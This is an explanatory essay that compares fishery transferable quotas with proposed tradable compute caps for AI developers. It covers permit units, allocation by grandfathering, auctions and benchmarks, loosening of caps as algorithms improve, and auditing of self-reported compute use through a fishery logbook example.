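# Tradable compute quotas for AI developers, and whether the holders can enforce their own limits

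## Tradable quotas in fisheries and for AI compute

A tradable quota system limits how much of a resource a group may use in total, divides that total into shares, and lets users buy and sell them. New Zealand, Iceland, the United States and other countries manage some of their fisheries this way. Policy writers have recently proposed a similar system for artificial intelligence (AI), in which a regulator would limit the total computing power, or compute, that AI developers may use and split it into permits they could trade. No such scheme appears to be in force as of late 2026, so claims about how one would work are arguments, models or analogies. Fisheries are worth examining mainly because most of the proposals would leave much of the measuring and reporting to developers, and fisheries have decades of experience with firms that report on their own compliance with a limit that costs them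 money.

### The open-access problem

Wild fish belong to nobody until somebody catches them. The National Research Council's *Sharing the Fish* (1999), written to answer questions from the US Congress about fishing quotas, classifies fish as a common-pool resource because it is hard to keep people out and each fish one person takes leaves one fewer for everyone else. A healthy stock produces a surplus each year, and a fleet that catches no more than that surplus can fish indefinitely. Under open access, where anyone with a boat may fish, nothing limits the catch to that surplus.

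A boat keeps all of its extra catch but shares the resulting loss with the rest of the fleet. Suppose that one extra tonne caught today reduces future catches by two tonnes, and that a hundred equal boats share the fishery. The boat that takes the extra tonne gains all of it and loses a hundredth of two tonnes, or 20 kilograms. Every skipper therefore gains by taking an extra tonne, even though each one leaves the fleet as a whole a tonne worse off. Restraint by one skipper does not help much, because another boat is likely to catch the fish left in the water (White 2006, *The Fishery as a Watery Commons*). The US catch of Atlantic cod fell from 118 million pounds in 1980 to 16 million in 2004.

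American regulators mostly responded by shortening seasons and limiting gear, vessel size and the number of trips. Owners then bought bigger boats and fished harder in the days they had left, a pattern known as a fishing derby. The Alaska halibut season shrank from more than 150 days in the early 1970s to an average of two or three days a year between 1980 and 1994. According to White, fleets under such rules were still likely to exceed the target catch, which led regulators to tighten the rules again.

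### One tonne of fish under an ITQ

An individual transferable quota (ITQ), usually called an "individual fishing quota" in American documents, gives each participant a fixed share of the catch, so nobody needs to race for it. The system needs a total allowable catch, percentage shares of that total, and credible monitoring and enforcement of those shares.

For example, a regulator might estimate the size of a fish stock and set the year's cap, called the total allowable catch, at 10,000 tonnes. A company with a 0.5% share would then have a quota of 50 tonnes for the year. It probably would have received that share free when the system began, based on its past catches. As of 1999, the National Research Council knew of no programme that had charged its first recipients. The quota expires at the end of the year, but the company keeps its share. If the stock weakens and the regulator lowers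 the cap to 8,000 tonnes, the company's quota falls to 40 tonnes.

The company expects to catch only 49 of its 50 tonnes, so it leases the remaining tonne to a skipper who has run short of quota. Both tell the regulator, which approves the transfer and moves one tonne from the company's account to the skipper's. If the company had sold part of its share instead, it would also have given up that fraction of every later year's cap.

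The skipper catches the tonne and brings it ashore. A buyer weighs it, and they file a landing record listing the vessel, species, weight and date. The regulator then deducts one tonne from the skipper's account, leaving it at zero. If the skipper lands a second tonne, he must find quota to cover it or face a penalty, such as a fine, a deduction from next year's quota or the loss of the right to fish. Because the regulator relies on landing records, it deducts nothing from the account for fish that the crew throws overboard, sells at an unwatched quay or records as another species.

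### How to count compute

Compute is the computing power used to train, test and run AI systems. It comes from specialised chips, many thousands of them in a large data centre. Developers can measure the work done in floating-point operations (FLOP), each of which is a single step of arithmetic. They can also measure compute by time, in chip-hours, which are often called GPU-hours because most AI chips descend from graphics processing units.

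A chip's speed determines how many FLOP it can perform in an hour. Nvidia's H100 can perform roughly 10¹⁵ operations a second at the precision common in training. If a training run gets 40% of that out of each chip, one H100 hour comes to about 1.4 × 10¹⁸ FLOP. *Computing Power and the Governance of AI*, by Heim, Anderljung and colleagues, gives 10²⁶ operations as an example of a regulatory threshold for a training run. On these assumptions, a run of that size takes about 70 million H100 hours, or 25,000 chips working for a little under four months. A badly organised run gets less out of each chip and needs more hours for the same FLOP, so a limit in hours and a limit in FLOP would constrain different firms.

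Large developers also use several kinds of chip at once. To add up their compute, an accountant has to convert each chip's use into a common unit such as the H100-equivalent hour, the amount of work an H100 does in an hour. This takes some judgement, because chips differ in memory and connection speed as well as in arithmetic speed. Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, noted that measures of training compute were not yet fully standardised.

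Even so, compute is easier to meter than anything else that goes into AI. Data and algorithms are easy to copy, but inspectors can count chips, and each chip can do only a limited amount of work per second. Sastry and colleagues argue that training at the largest scale takes thousands of these chips in buildings that draw a great deal of power, and that very few companies can make the chips at all. Cloud companies already do much of the metering because they bill by the GPU-hour. A data centre's operator can see how many chips a customer uses, of what type and when, without reading the customer's data. Heim and colleagues add that internet traffic gives some indication of what a cluster is for, because one that serves customers needs constant traffic, while one that trains a model mostly reads data stored on site. The United Nations' *Verification of frontier AI* (2025) lists the amount of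 compute, and its division between training and running models, among the things that outsiders can verify now or in the near future.

Developers rent much of the compute they use, so a total based on the chips they own would miss a good part of it. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) estimates use and ownership separately for this reason. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* also estimates that OpenAI used 10% to 15% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025, and that the five best-resourced developers together probably used less than half. A cap on those five alone would probably have left most AI compute uncovered, with obvious room for leakage, in which limited work moves to firms or places outside the cap. Epoch AI thinks the five developers' share may grow a good deal within a few years, though.

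A compute cap fixes the number of FLOP or H100-equivalent hours that all holders together may use in a period. It might apply only to very large training runs, or only to capabilities research compute, meaning compute used to make AI systems more capable rather than to serve customers or do safety research.

### The two systems side by side

*What carbon markets can teach us about governing frontier AI* (Christoph, 2026) proposes the closest equivalent to an ITQ for AI, modeled on emissions trading. A regulator would cap the compute available for high-stakes training runs, and developers would obtain and trade permits. Random audits with escalating penalties would be used to enforce the system. The table compares this kind of scheme with a fishery.

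| Part | Fishery with ITQs | Compute scheme |
|---|---|---|
| Shared problem | A boat keeps its whole catch and bears a fraction of the harm to the stock | A developer keeps the gain from its compute and bears a fraction of the risk |
| Cap | Tonnes a year, from an estimate of the stock | FLOP or H100-equivalent hours per period, from a judgement about risk |
| Share | A lasting percentage of the cap | A lasting percentage, or permits that a regulator auctions each period |
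| Transfer | Sale of the share, or lease of the year's tonnes | Sale or lease of permits |
| Record | Landing record: vessel, species, weight | Workload log: chip type, hours, purpose |
| Outside check | Inspection at the dock, comparison with buyers' books | Random audits, comparison with cloud bills |
| Penalty | Fines, deductions, loss of quota | Escalating penalties, in Christoph's plan |
| Ways round it | Discards, secret landings, wrong species | Unlogged chips, wrong purpose, runs split up to stay under a threshold |

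Quota systems for fisheries and AI compute have fairly similar parts, but their limits protect different things. Fish left in the sea breed, which gives quota holders a larger cap in later years, whereas an unused chip-hour is lost. Sastry and colleagues describe compute as having the key attributes of a private good, since whoever possesses a chip can keep others from using it, so compute is not really a commons. If AI developers share anything like a fish stock, it is safety, because a developer that hurries gets the benefit of being early while the danger falls on its rivals and on people who have never used its products. This is still a kind of open-access problem, but nobody can measure safety the way a fish stock is surveyed, and a holder who shows restraint cannot expect a larger quota later in return.

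A compute cap also limits an input, whereas an ITQ limits an output, so it is closer to a limit on days at sea than to a limit on tonnes landed. This should be of some concern to its supporters, because skippers' ingenuity and better technology often defeated input limits in American fisheries. AI researchers keep finding ways to reach a given level of capability with less compute, so a cap that stays the same in FLOP allows more capable systems each year. Some powerful specialised models also need little compute. AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins, took fewer than 10²³ operations, a thousandth of the threshold mentioned above. These problems don't rule out trading in inputs, and the National Research Council thought that fisheries without a total allowable catch could still use transferable units of effort. But whoever sets a compute cap would have to keep revising it, much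 as fishery managers revise theirs when the stock changes.

Fisheries and AI compute also differ in how use is recorded. When fish are landed, the buyer has his own reasons to weigh them accurately. For rented compute, the cloud company's bill provides a similar record. A developer that runs its own chips in its own building has no such counterparty, and the only record of what the chips did may be the developer's own log.

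### Three meanings of self-enforcement

People who say an industry can enforce its own limits may mean any of three arrangements, and evidence for one often doesn't support the others.

The least demanding arrangement is self-reporting, in which the holder measures and reports its own use and somebody else decides what to do about it. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) starts with self-reporting. Each company would keep a database of all the compute it uses, in GPU-hours, and publish a summary. One example entry is a research job of 96,000 GPU-hours on Nvidia's GB200 chips. Self-reporting fails if the holder leaves out some of its catch or compute use, or records it under the wrong heading.

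In a paid audit, the quota holder still produces the figures but pays an independent auditor to check them, as companies do with their accounts. Verified compute allocation disclosure (VCAD), in which a developer regularly reports what it used its compute for and an auditor checks the report, could work this way, though Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, would like government support for the auditors. A paid audit is weak if the auditor sees too little or depends too much on the client.

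The most extensive form of self-enforcement is group policing, in which the holders watch one another and punish a member that breaks the limit by fining it, expelling it or withholding something it needs. They must be able to detect defection, which means breaking or leaving an agreed limit to gain on those who keep it, and be willing to act on what they find even when doing so hurts their own interests. In the United States, the arrangement would also have to be legal. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* warns that joint commitments by AI developers to slow down raise serious antitrust issues, since a court could see them as a deal among competitors to restrict output.

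A scheme can mix these. In Christoph's plan, the regulator controls the cap, the audits and the penalties, so developers would supply some of the numbers but enforce very little themselves. In an industry agreement without a regulator, members would have to police each other from the start.

Supporters of quotas argue that the owner of a lasting share has reason to keep to the limit, and to want others to keep to it, because the share's value depends on the limit. If that holds for a fishing company with 0.5% of a catch, it might also hold for a developer with a lasting share of a compute cap.

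The National Research Council's report says that people who have earned or bought fishing quota may be more likely to care for the resource, but that auctions have this effect only if the quota is sold once or for a long term. Permits that a regulator sold again every year would not have it. Even long-term quota can be less secure than it looks, because American law treats fishing quota as a privilege that the government may change or revoke without compensation.

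### Why the question is live in late 2026

In the autumn of 2026, the heads of several AI companies publicly supported pacing, the deliberate delay of when AI systems of a given capability are developed. They have generally not asked for compute caps. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) sets out principles for a law to slow the most advanced development. The law would bind Anthropic, the company he runs, among others. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* reports that, instead of limiting compute, he would prefer to block models that pass certain capability thresholds without matching gains in safety. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI chief scientist urges industry limits on AI development*, Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, suggested common limits based partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next piece of text.

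Compute becomes relevant again when someone has to check such promises. *How to pace the US frontier*, from the AI Futures Project, describes a rule under which companies could use a model for AI research only if it had finished training perhaps nine months earlier. The rule does not mention compute, but a company could secretly break it on unmonitored chips. Lifland therefore argues that nearly every restriction on inputs to AI research needs verified compute disclosures. He advocates these disclosures and rates his confidence as medium, but his reasoning seems sound for any limit on work that a company does in private. A post by his colleagues Larsen and Dean (2026) goes further and considers a direct 15% cap on capabilities research from January 2027. Their sample disclosure shows a company using 64% of its compute for capabilities research and 19% to serve customers. In both cases, the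 figures would come from the company's own logs, and an auditor would review them afterwards.

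## Deciding what a permit counts and how the cap is shared

Fishery managers count quota in tonnes because they want to conserve a weight of fish. Nobody has a unit like that for the danger from AI, so each proposal picks something a regulator can count and relies on it to rise and fall with the danger. The choice matters because a developer that is short of permits will cut back only on what the permits count.

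### The proposals and their units

Christoph's permits would cover compute for large training runs. *AI Cap-and-Trade* (Bornstein and Bedi, 2026) would ration the power that companies use for inference (running finished models for customers). The AI Futures Project and two of its members, Dean and Larsen, would limit the share of a developer's compute that goes to capabilities research. The blogger felipecalerof, in *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?*, would limit the amount of compute used for that research. Plan A, the policy package in the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* scenario, caps the number of chips. The group has also suggested limiting the capability of the models a company may use for AI research.

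| What the limit counts | Proposal | Form of the limit | Tradable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute for high-stakes training runs | Christoph | Total cap, weighted by assessed risk | Yes |
| Power for inference | Bornstein and Bedi | Yearly allowance for each company | Yes |
| Share of compute spent on capabilities research | AI Futures Project; Dean and Larsen | Maximum or minimum shares for each company | No |
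| Amount of research compute | felipecalerof | Yearly cap for each company, with a tax below it | No |
| Chips | AI Futures Project | National cap that grows each year | Yes |
| Capability level | AI Futures Project | Ban on using recent models for AI research | No |

### Large training runs

Training compute is the usual stand-in for risk. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* suggests that courts and regulators might rely on it even where no law sets a threshold.

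Under Christoph's proposal, a regulator would use compute thresholds and related signs of capability to decide which training runs are high-stakes. Independent evaluations would help determine a multiplier that raises or lowers the number of permits each developer needs. Suppose a permit covers a million H100-equivalent hours and a developer plans a run of 70 million hours, or about 10²⁶ operations. It would need 56 permits with a multiplier of 0.8 and 105 with a multiplier of 1.5. (Christoph gives no multipliers, so these are invented.) If better safeguards moved the developer from the higher multiplier to the lower one, it would need 49 fewer permits, and this reward for safety is the main attraction of the design.

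With weighting, though, the cap no longer fixes how much compute developers use, since 1,000 permits cover 1,000 million hours at a multiplier of one but 1,250 million if every developer earns 0.8. Weighting also makes an evaluator's opinion worth a lot of money. Risk evaluation for AI is a young field, and evaluators would probably struggle to defend the difference between 0.8 and 1.0 against a large company's lawyers.

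A larger problem is that much research happens outside the big runs. felipecalerof puts the final training run at only about 10% of a developer's research compute, although that figure comes mainly from one estimate for one company in one year. The rest goes to work such as experiments, failed runs and generating training data, most of which a developer could do without a permit. Developers can also get better results by using more compute when a model runs. Ord argues in *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* that the effects on governance depend heavily on whether this extra inference serves customers or feeds further training inside the company. A permit that counted only the original training run would exclude this compute in both cases.

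Fixed training thresholds have the same weakness. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) cites thresholds of 10²⁵ FLOP in the European Union's AI Act and 10²⁶ in the US AI Diffusion Framework, which Washington has since withdrawn. *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* (Ruiloba Portilla, 2026) examines a much stricter proposal from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants an international halt to superintelligence development. The proposal would ban runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, or roughly 700,000 H100 hours, and require developers to declare runs above 10²². These rules leave developers nothing to trade, because a run is either above the threshold or below it. Christoph concedes that developers might split up their workloads to stay below a threshold, and Casper, Bailey and Schreier warn more generally in *Practical Principles for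 AI Cost and Compute Accounting* that ambiguous ways of counting compute create loopholes.

### Power for inference

Bornstein and Bedi want to reduce emissions and help small companies and universities compete with large companies, not to slow AI down. A governing body would hand out allowances in units such as a megawatt, and a company that exceeded its allowances would pay a harsh penalty. They estimate that OpenAI uses 850,000 kilowatt-hours a day on inference, based on 2.5 billion prompts a day at about a third of a watt-hour each. That averages about 35 megawatts, so OpenAI would need about 35 one-megawatt allowances. The prompt count is from 2025 and is probably much higher now.

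They leave training out on purpose, because they think a cap on all AI development would be unrealistic and would damage research. For anyone interested in pacing, this limits the wrong activity. A company could train a far stronger model without using any allowances, while the cap restricted its customers. The AI Futures Project would instead require companies to use at least 70% of their compute on inference for outside customers, since chips that serve customers are not being used to improve the next model. A regulator that adopted both ideas would be capping inference while requiring companies to devote most of their compute to it.

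### Capabilities research

The AI Futures Project's August proposal adds a 25% minimum for "transparent" safety research to the 70% minimum, which leaves at most 5% for everything else. The company would have to publish all code and outputs from the safety compute, with limited exceptions. Auditors then wouldn't need to decide whether a project was really about safety, and the company would have little reason to use that compute for advances its rivals could copy.

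Dean and Larsen's 15% cap, from November, would limit capabilities research directly. They roughly estimate that it would delay an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems rapidly speed up AI research, by a year. They say they are not very confident in any given detail. The Institute for Progress (IFP) would give companies incentives to move compute to other uses only after automated AI research crossed a threshold for severe risk.

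Dean and Larsen count any work that improves capabilities, even if it also improves safety. That includes experiments on algorithms and data, generating or filtering data, training stronger models, and using models internally for any of these. Work for customers also counts if the company later trains on the results. They admit they have no crisp definition and that there are many edge cases. Because a developer's usage depends on how its jobs are labeled as well as how large they are, developers could easily cheat by mislabeling jobs, and auditors would have to check both the labels and the hours.

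A cap on a share is also fairly loose, because the limit rises with the company's total compute. Dean and Larsen's sample company starts with 64% of its compute in capabilities research, so a 15% cap initially cuts that work by a little more than a factor of four. But *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka, 2026) cites an estimate that the compute behind frontier models is doubling every six months. If the company's total grew that fast, the 15% share would allow as much capabilities research as before the cap after about 13 months. The sample disclosure also counts idle chips in the total, so a company might be able to loosen its limit by buying chips and leaving them switched off.

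Shares would also be awkward to trade. One percentage point of a large developer's compute might equal ten points of a small developer's, so traders would first have to convert shares into hours or FLOP.

felipecalerof starts with an amount. Each company would have a yearly cap on research compute and would pay a tax that gets steeper as it approaches the cap. A separate limit on single training runs would serve as a backstop, because a huge run is harder to disguise as customer work than a thousand small experiments are. A company could earn a higher cap with an approved safety case, which is a documented argument that it can manage the risks of faster progress. The tax is meant for harms that grow gradually with AI progress, such as social disruption, and the cap for harms that might arrive suddenly. felipecalerof would count FLOP, including failed runs, on the grounds that chip-hours are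 easier to game and affect companies unevenly. Dean and Larsen prefer GPU-hours.

The same post finds cap-and-trade less attractive for AI than for carbon. A tonne of carbon does the same harm wherever a factory emits it, but a FLOP of research at a leading developer is not equivalent to a FLOP at a startup. Trading could make matters worse if the companies willing to pay most for permits were also the most dangerous, which seems quite likely. Christoph's multipliers partly address this by requiring riskier developers to use more permits per hour.

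felipecalerof acknowledges that separate caps for each company bind only the leaders and let the followers catch up, and that a company might split in two to get a second cap. A fixed total of tradable permits handles splitting better, because the new company has no permits until it buys some.

### Chips

Plan A, as quoted in the LessWrong review *Plan A by AI 2040*, has participating countries limit their total production of robots and compute to fourfold growth a year. By 2032 in the plan, the United States has a cap of 80 million robots and 5 billion H100-equivalent chips, and a robot permit costs around $200,000. Rodriguez and Cox, summarizing an interview about the plan, write that the proceeds of compute cap-and-trade pay for a citizens' dividend. The permits would therefore spread income as well as limit growth. Growiec and colleagues include state-issued compute and robot permits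 in their survey of redistributive policies because they expect the owners of compute and robots to receive most of the income in a heavily automated economy.

Chips are probably the easiest of these units to count. Under Plan A, chip factories, large buyers and data centres would register with the government and accept inspections, according to Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*. Buyers would also need permission to resell their chips, which could slow trading. But a chip permit doesn't limit how the chips are used, so a developer could move all of its chips from customers to research overnight without buying another permit. The cap would also let the total grow fourfold a year, or double every six months, which is the rate that Growiec and colleagues cite for today. Plan A presumably assumes that uncapped growth would be much faster by the 2030s.

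An international cap also has to be divided between countries. The LessWrong reviewer expects the robot cap to be the hardest part of the deal to negotiate, partly because there is no obvious way to split it. A limit per person would reduce China's lead in robots, while the United States would object to a limit based on how many robots each country already had. A chip cap would also be hard to split, though the two countries would probably take opposite positions to these, since China is short of chips.

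In January 2025 the United States' AI Diffusion Framework set allocations for the advanced chips that many countries could import. Countries could not trade their allocations. The next administration withdrew the framework that May, before most of it took effect, so it provides little evidence about how such allocations work in practice.

A narrower American rule of 16 November 2026 is now in force. As ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* explains, it requires a licence to supply chips to any foreign data centre that gives Chinese companies access to more than about 760 H100s' worth of compute. The rule depends on who uses the chips as well as who owns them, but it does not currently cover a Chinese company that rents chips in Virginia. A cap on the chips that developers own would also miss the chips they rent.

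### Capability levels

A limit on capability would most directly address what supporters of pacing worry about, but it is hard to turn into a permit. The AI Futures Project suggests tracking progress with a measure such as the Epoch Capabilities Index, ideally with some private tests to make it harder for companies to game. But the group bases the limit itself on a model's age, which is a poor guide to its capability. A company that made a large leap could still use the new model for research after about nine months.

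Nobody seems to have proposed capability permits that developers could trade, perhaps partly because capability scores can't be added together the way hours of compute can. If one developer buys 50 million hours from another, the total stays the same, but two models that score 150 on an index are not equivalent to one that scores 300. Developers also can't be sure how capable a model will be until they have used the compute to train it. A regulator could auction a few licences to build models above some capability level, which would limit the number of companies at the frontier without limiting how capable their models became.

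Risk might, in principle, be easier to trade. In the AI Futures Project's most ambitious option, independent assessors would hold each company below a maximum risk, such as a 1% chance of existential catastrophe per month. Small probabilities roughly add up, so companies could buy and sell shares of a total risk limit. The group doesn't suggest such trading, and it admits that the assessments would be subjective.

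Hours of compute spent on capabilities research look like the most workable unit for a market, provided that somebody can check that the compute is labeled correctly. They cover most of the work that pacing is supposed to slow, and developers can trade them without changing the total.

### Dividing 1,000 permits among five developers

Suppose a regulator issues 1,000 permits a year, each good for one million H100-equivalent hours of capabilities research compute. Five imaginary developers hold them. Alder has 400, Birch 300, Cedar 150, Dogwood 100 and Elm 50. The total is a billion hours, or about 114,000 H100s running all year. This is small by current standards, since ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese developers can use rented clusters totaling about 1.2 million H100s for frontier work.

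One way to arrive at this split is to give out permits according to past use, which economists call grandfathering. Bornstein and Bedi write it as

A = γH

where A is a company's allowance, H is its use in a baseline period, and γ is a fraction below one. If the five developers had used 500, 375, 187.5, 125 and 62.5 million hours in the baseline year, and γ were 0.8, they would receive exactly 400, 300, 150, 100 and 50 permits. Their combined use would fall from 1,250 million hours to 1,000 million.

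Grandfathering gives the regulator firm control of the total, because nothing a developer does after the baseline year changes H. Existing companies are also likely to support it, which may be why fishery managers often used it. But a developer that expects the scheme can raise its allowance by using more compute beforehand, and a newcomer with no history has to buy every permit from its rivals. Bornstein and Bedi add that grandfathering does less than other methods to encourage investment in efficient technology.

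If the regulator auctioned the permits at $1 million each, or a dollar an hour, it would collect $1 billion, including $400 million from Alder if Alder bought as many as before. Christoph would spend the money on audits, evaluation and safety in countries that lack them. Newcomers can bid on equal terms, but a rich company can outbid everyone else, and any permit market risks concentration.

Bornstein and Bedi oppose selling allowances because they expect that AI companies would move abroad to avoid the cost. They point out that many of the leading carbon markets, including those of the European Union, China, California and South Korea, give allowances away partly to prevent this kind of leakage. (The European market also auctions a large part of its allowances.)

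Research compute still has a permit cost when the permits are free. If Alder uses a permit it could have sold for $1 million, it gives up $1 million, just as it would if it had bought the permit. In a working market, free allocation and auctions therefore put the same pressure on developers to economise, and they differ mainly in who gets the money.

A benchmark is the third common method. Bornstein and Bedi give the formula as

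A = O × B × C

where O is the company's output, B is the benchmark for how much each unit of output should require, and C is an assistance factor that the regulator can set at one or vary to reward or punish particular companies. In a steel industry, O would be tonnes of steel and B would be tonnes of carbon dioxide per tonne of steel. A mill that is cleaner than the benchmark receives more allowances than it needs and can sell the rest. Existing schemes base B on, for example, 90% of the average company's efficiency or the best tenth of producers.

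### Why a benchmark doesn't fix the total

For AI, Bornstein and Bedi propose the company's own FLOP as the output and watts per FLOP as the benchmark. (Joules per FLOP would be more consistent, because a watt is a rate of energy use.) If E is the power a company actually needs per FLOP, its allowance A lets it perform A/E FLOP.

Suppose O is the company's current output and C is one. The company needs O × E in allowances and receives O × B, so it has enough whenever E is no greater than B, whatever the value of O. A company that meets the benchmark can therefore perform as many FLOP as it likes. With trading, the same holds for the industry as a whole, which only has to meet the benchmark on average. Such a rule is an efficiency standard, and calling it a cap is misleading.

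Regulators can use past output instead, as the European system does with a two-year average. Last year's use then limits this year's. Bornstein and Bedi expect a falling benchmark to reduce the total number of FLOP, but it does so only when the regulator tightens the benchmark faster than chips improve. If the regulator tightens B by 10% and new chips need 20% less power per FLOP, companies can perform 12.5% more FLOP than before, and next year's allowances will start from that higher figure.

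FLOP are also a poor choice of output. It makes sense to reward a mill for producing the same steel with less carbon because people want steel, but they want FLOP only for what they can compute with them. If a company finds an algorithm that answers the same questions with half as many FLOP, its O falls by half and so does its future allowance. The formula rewards efficient chips but penalises efficient algorithms, although the paper's stated aim is to encourage both.

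A regulator could keep the benchmark and restore a fixed total by scaling all the allowances down together, but that would bring back the race that quotas are meant to end. Suppose the five developers in the example are equally efficient and Alder, expecting the scheme, raises its use from 500 million hours to 750 million. The five now use 1,500 million hours, so the regulator has to scale every allowance down to two-thirds. Alder gets 500 permits, Birch 250, Cedar 125, Dogwood 83 and Elm 42. By using more compute, Alder has taken 100 permits from the other four.

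### Whether a market price reduces use

Bornstein and Bedi also offer a mathematical result, which is that rational companies use fewer FLOP under cap-and-trade than without it. In their model, a company that uses x FLOP gets a model with an error of x^(−k), where k is a positive number that determines how quickly extra compute reduces the error. Each FLOP costs a. The company wants low error and low cost, so it chooses x to maximise

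−x^(−k) − ax

It should keep adding compute until the benefit of one more FLOP, kx^(−k−1), equals its cost, a. Solving for x gives

x = (k/a)^(1/(k+1))

Now give the company an allowance of F FLOP and let it buy or sell allowances at a price b. Any allowance it does not use is worth money, so it sells F − x of them, or buys if that number is negative. It then maximises

−x^(−k) − ax + b(F − x)

Using one more FLOP now costs a in electricity and equipment, plus b because the company can no longer sell that allowance. The benefit has to equal a + b, which gives

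x = (k/(a + b))^(1/(k+1))

This is smaller than before whenever b is positive. With k = 1 and a = b = 0.01, use falls from 10 to 7.07. A company with an allowance of 10 sells the remaining 2.93, and its score in the model improves from −0.200 to −0.183. F doesn't appear in the formula for x, so a free allocation doesn't change the pressure to economise.

The algebra is correct, but the result assumes a price. Suppose every company in the market is identical and has an allowance of 10. At a price of 0.01, every company wants to sell 2.93 allowances and nobody wants to buy any. The price has to fall until use matches the allowances, and this happens at

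b = k/F^(k+1) − a

which is 1/100 − 0.01, or zero. Each company goes on using 10, and the scheme has no effect. The table shows what happens with smaller allowances.

| Allowance for each company | Market price | Use by each company | Company's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 10 | −0.200 |
| 8 | 0.0056 | 8 | −0.205 |
| 7.07 | 0.0100 | 7.07 | −0.212 |
| 5 | 0.0300 | 5 | −0.250 |

The regulator must first cut allowances to 7.07 to produce the price that Bornstein and Bedi assume, so the cap reduces use and the price results from the cap. Companies are worse off in every row where use falls, so the gain in Bornstein and Bedi's example depends on finding a buyer outside it. If companies differ, some will buy permits and others will sell them, and this trading can reduce the cost of meeting the cap. But trading can't reduce total use unless the regulator issues fewer permits than companies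 want.

According to Christoph, regulators issued too many permits in the early years of Europe's carbon market, the price crashed, and the market recovered only after they tightened the cap. A compute regulator would face similar pressure to issue permits generously at the start, particularly if developers reported their own past use.

Allowances based on past output further weaken the price's effect on use. Suppose each FLOP a company uses this year earns it 0.9 of an allowance next year, as a benchmark at 90% of average would for a typical company. If the price stays at 0.01, and ignoring interest, using an allowance really costs the company only a tenth of its price, or 0.001. Use then falls from 10 to about 9.5 instead of to 7.07.

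### Why the same cap allows more each year

Even a well-chosen cap loosens as algorithms improve. An older report by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS) estimated that the cost of training a model to a given level falls by a factor of about 1,000 in five years, or roughly 4 a year. Part of that fall comes from cheaper hardware, which doesn't loosen a cap that counts H100-equivalent hours. Astral Codex Ten estimates that chip prices per FLOP fall 30% a year, which leaves a factor of about 2.8 a year from better algorithms and training methods.

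This rough figure combines two sources from different years, so the present rate could be quite different. Astral Codex Ten also reports a much faster fall in the price of running models, at 98% a year per token (a short piece of text), though prices depend on competition and profit margins as well as on algorithms.

If efficiency grows 2.8 times a year, a million H100-equivalent hours will do as much after three years as 22 million did at the start. Fishing boats improve much more slowly, with fisheries scientists usually estimating that better engines, electronics and nets increase a boat's fishing power by a few per cent a year. At 3%, a limit on days at sea takes about 23 years to become half as strict, compared with about eight months for the compute cap.

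Cutting the cap delays developers less than one might expect. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* points out that each step up in capability takes multiplicatively more compute, so a developer that gives up a large share of its compute loses less capability than the size of the cut suggests. At the same rate of improvement, a developer whose compute was halved would be back where it started in eight months.

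A cap on research compute should slow this erosion somewhat, because developers need compute to discover better algorithms. felipecalerof prefers such a cap to a limit on training runs for this reason. Some progress would continue anyway through published research and ideas that spread between companies. A limit on training runs would also block some discoveries, since certain methods work only at very large scale. The factor of 2.8 is therefore best read as applying without a cap on research compute, and nobody knows how far a cap would reduce it.

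Converting chips into H100-equivalents can also loosen the cap. If the regulator counts a new chip as two H100s when it does the work of two and a half, its owner gets 25% more work from each permit. Dean and Larsen would make companies publish their conversion ratios, which would at least let outsiders dispute them.

The regulator can respond by issuing fewer permits each year. To hold the five developers to the same effective compute, it would have to cut the 1,000 permits to 357 after one year and 128 after two. If it wanted to slow progress without stopping it, it might let effective compute double each year and issue 714 permits in the second year. Alder's permits would then fall from 400 to 286, and Elm's from 50 to 36.

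These cuts are much easier to make if developers own percentages of the cap, as ITQ owners do, than if they own fixed numbers of permits, which the regulator would have to buy back or cancel. But Alder would own 40% of a cap that was supposed to keep falling, whereas a fishery's cap can rise again when the fish stock recovers. Alder's share would hold its value only if the price of a permit rose at least as fast as the number of permits fell.

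## Measuring and auditing reported use

Alder's 400 permits limit its research compute only if somebody can tell how many hours it has used. Alder knows best because it keeps the logs, but it also gains from underreporting. Skippers who record their own catch are in much the same position, and British Columbia's groundfish fishery has a well-documented way of checking their records.

### The logbook audit in British Columbia

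Groundfish live near the seabed, and boats that fish for them with hooks, lines and traps catch many species at once. Before 2006, a boat licensed for halibut often threw its rockfish back dead, and nobody had a reliable count of these discards. The federal regulator, Fisheries and Oceans Canada, wanted the industry to account for its whole catch. Putting an observer on every boat would have cost too much for a fleet with many one- or two-person crews, so a committee of fishermen and officials spent about two years designing a cheaper monitoring system. It started in spring 2006, along with transferable quotas.

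The system produces several records of the same fish. The skipper's logbook lists how many of each species came up in each haul, including any the crew threw back. Cameras film the side of the boat whenever the crew hauls gear, and a satellite positioning system linked to the winch records the location of each haul. At the dock, an independent contractor counts and weighs the landed fish. Crews must keep every rockfish, partly because reviewers can't always tell the species apart on video.

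Stanley, Olsen and Fedoruk (2009) describe the audit in *Independent Validation of the Accuracy of Yelloweye Rockfish Catch Estimates*. Within two weeks of landing, a reviewer picks 10% of each trip's hauls at random, with a minimum of one, and counts the fish in the footage. If the counts match the log within a set tolerance, the whole trip's log becomes the official record. If they don't, the skipper may have to pay for a review of all the trip's footage and for an observer on the next trip. The auditors also compare the log with the dockside count, which shows whether the crew recorded fish and then dumped them, used them as bait or sold them before landing. The paper gives no figure for the tolerance, but its example of how a skipper might cheat treats a 5% discrepancy as small enough to pass.

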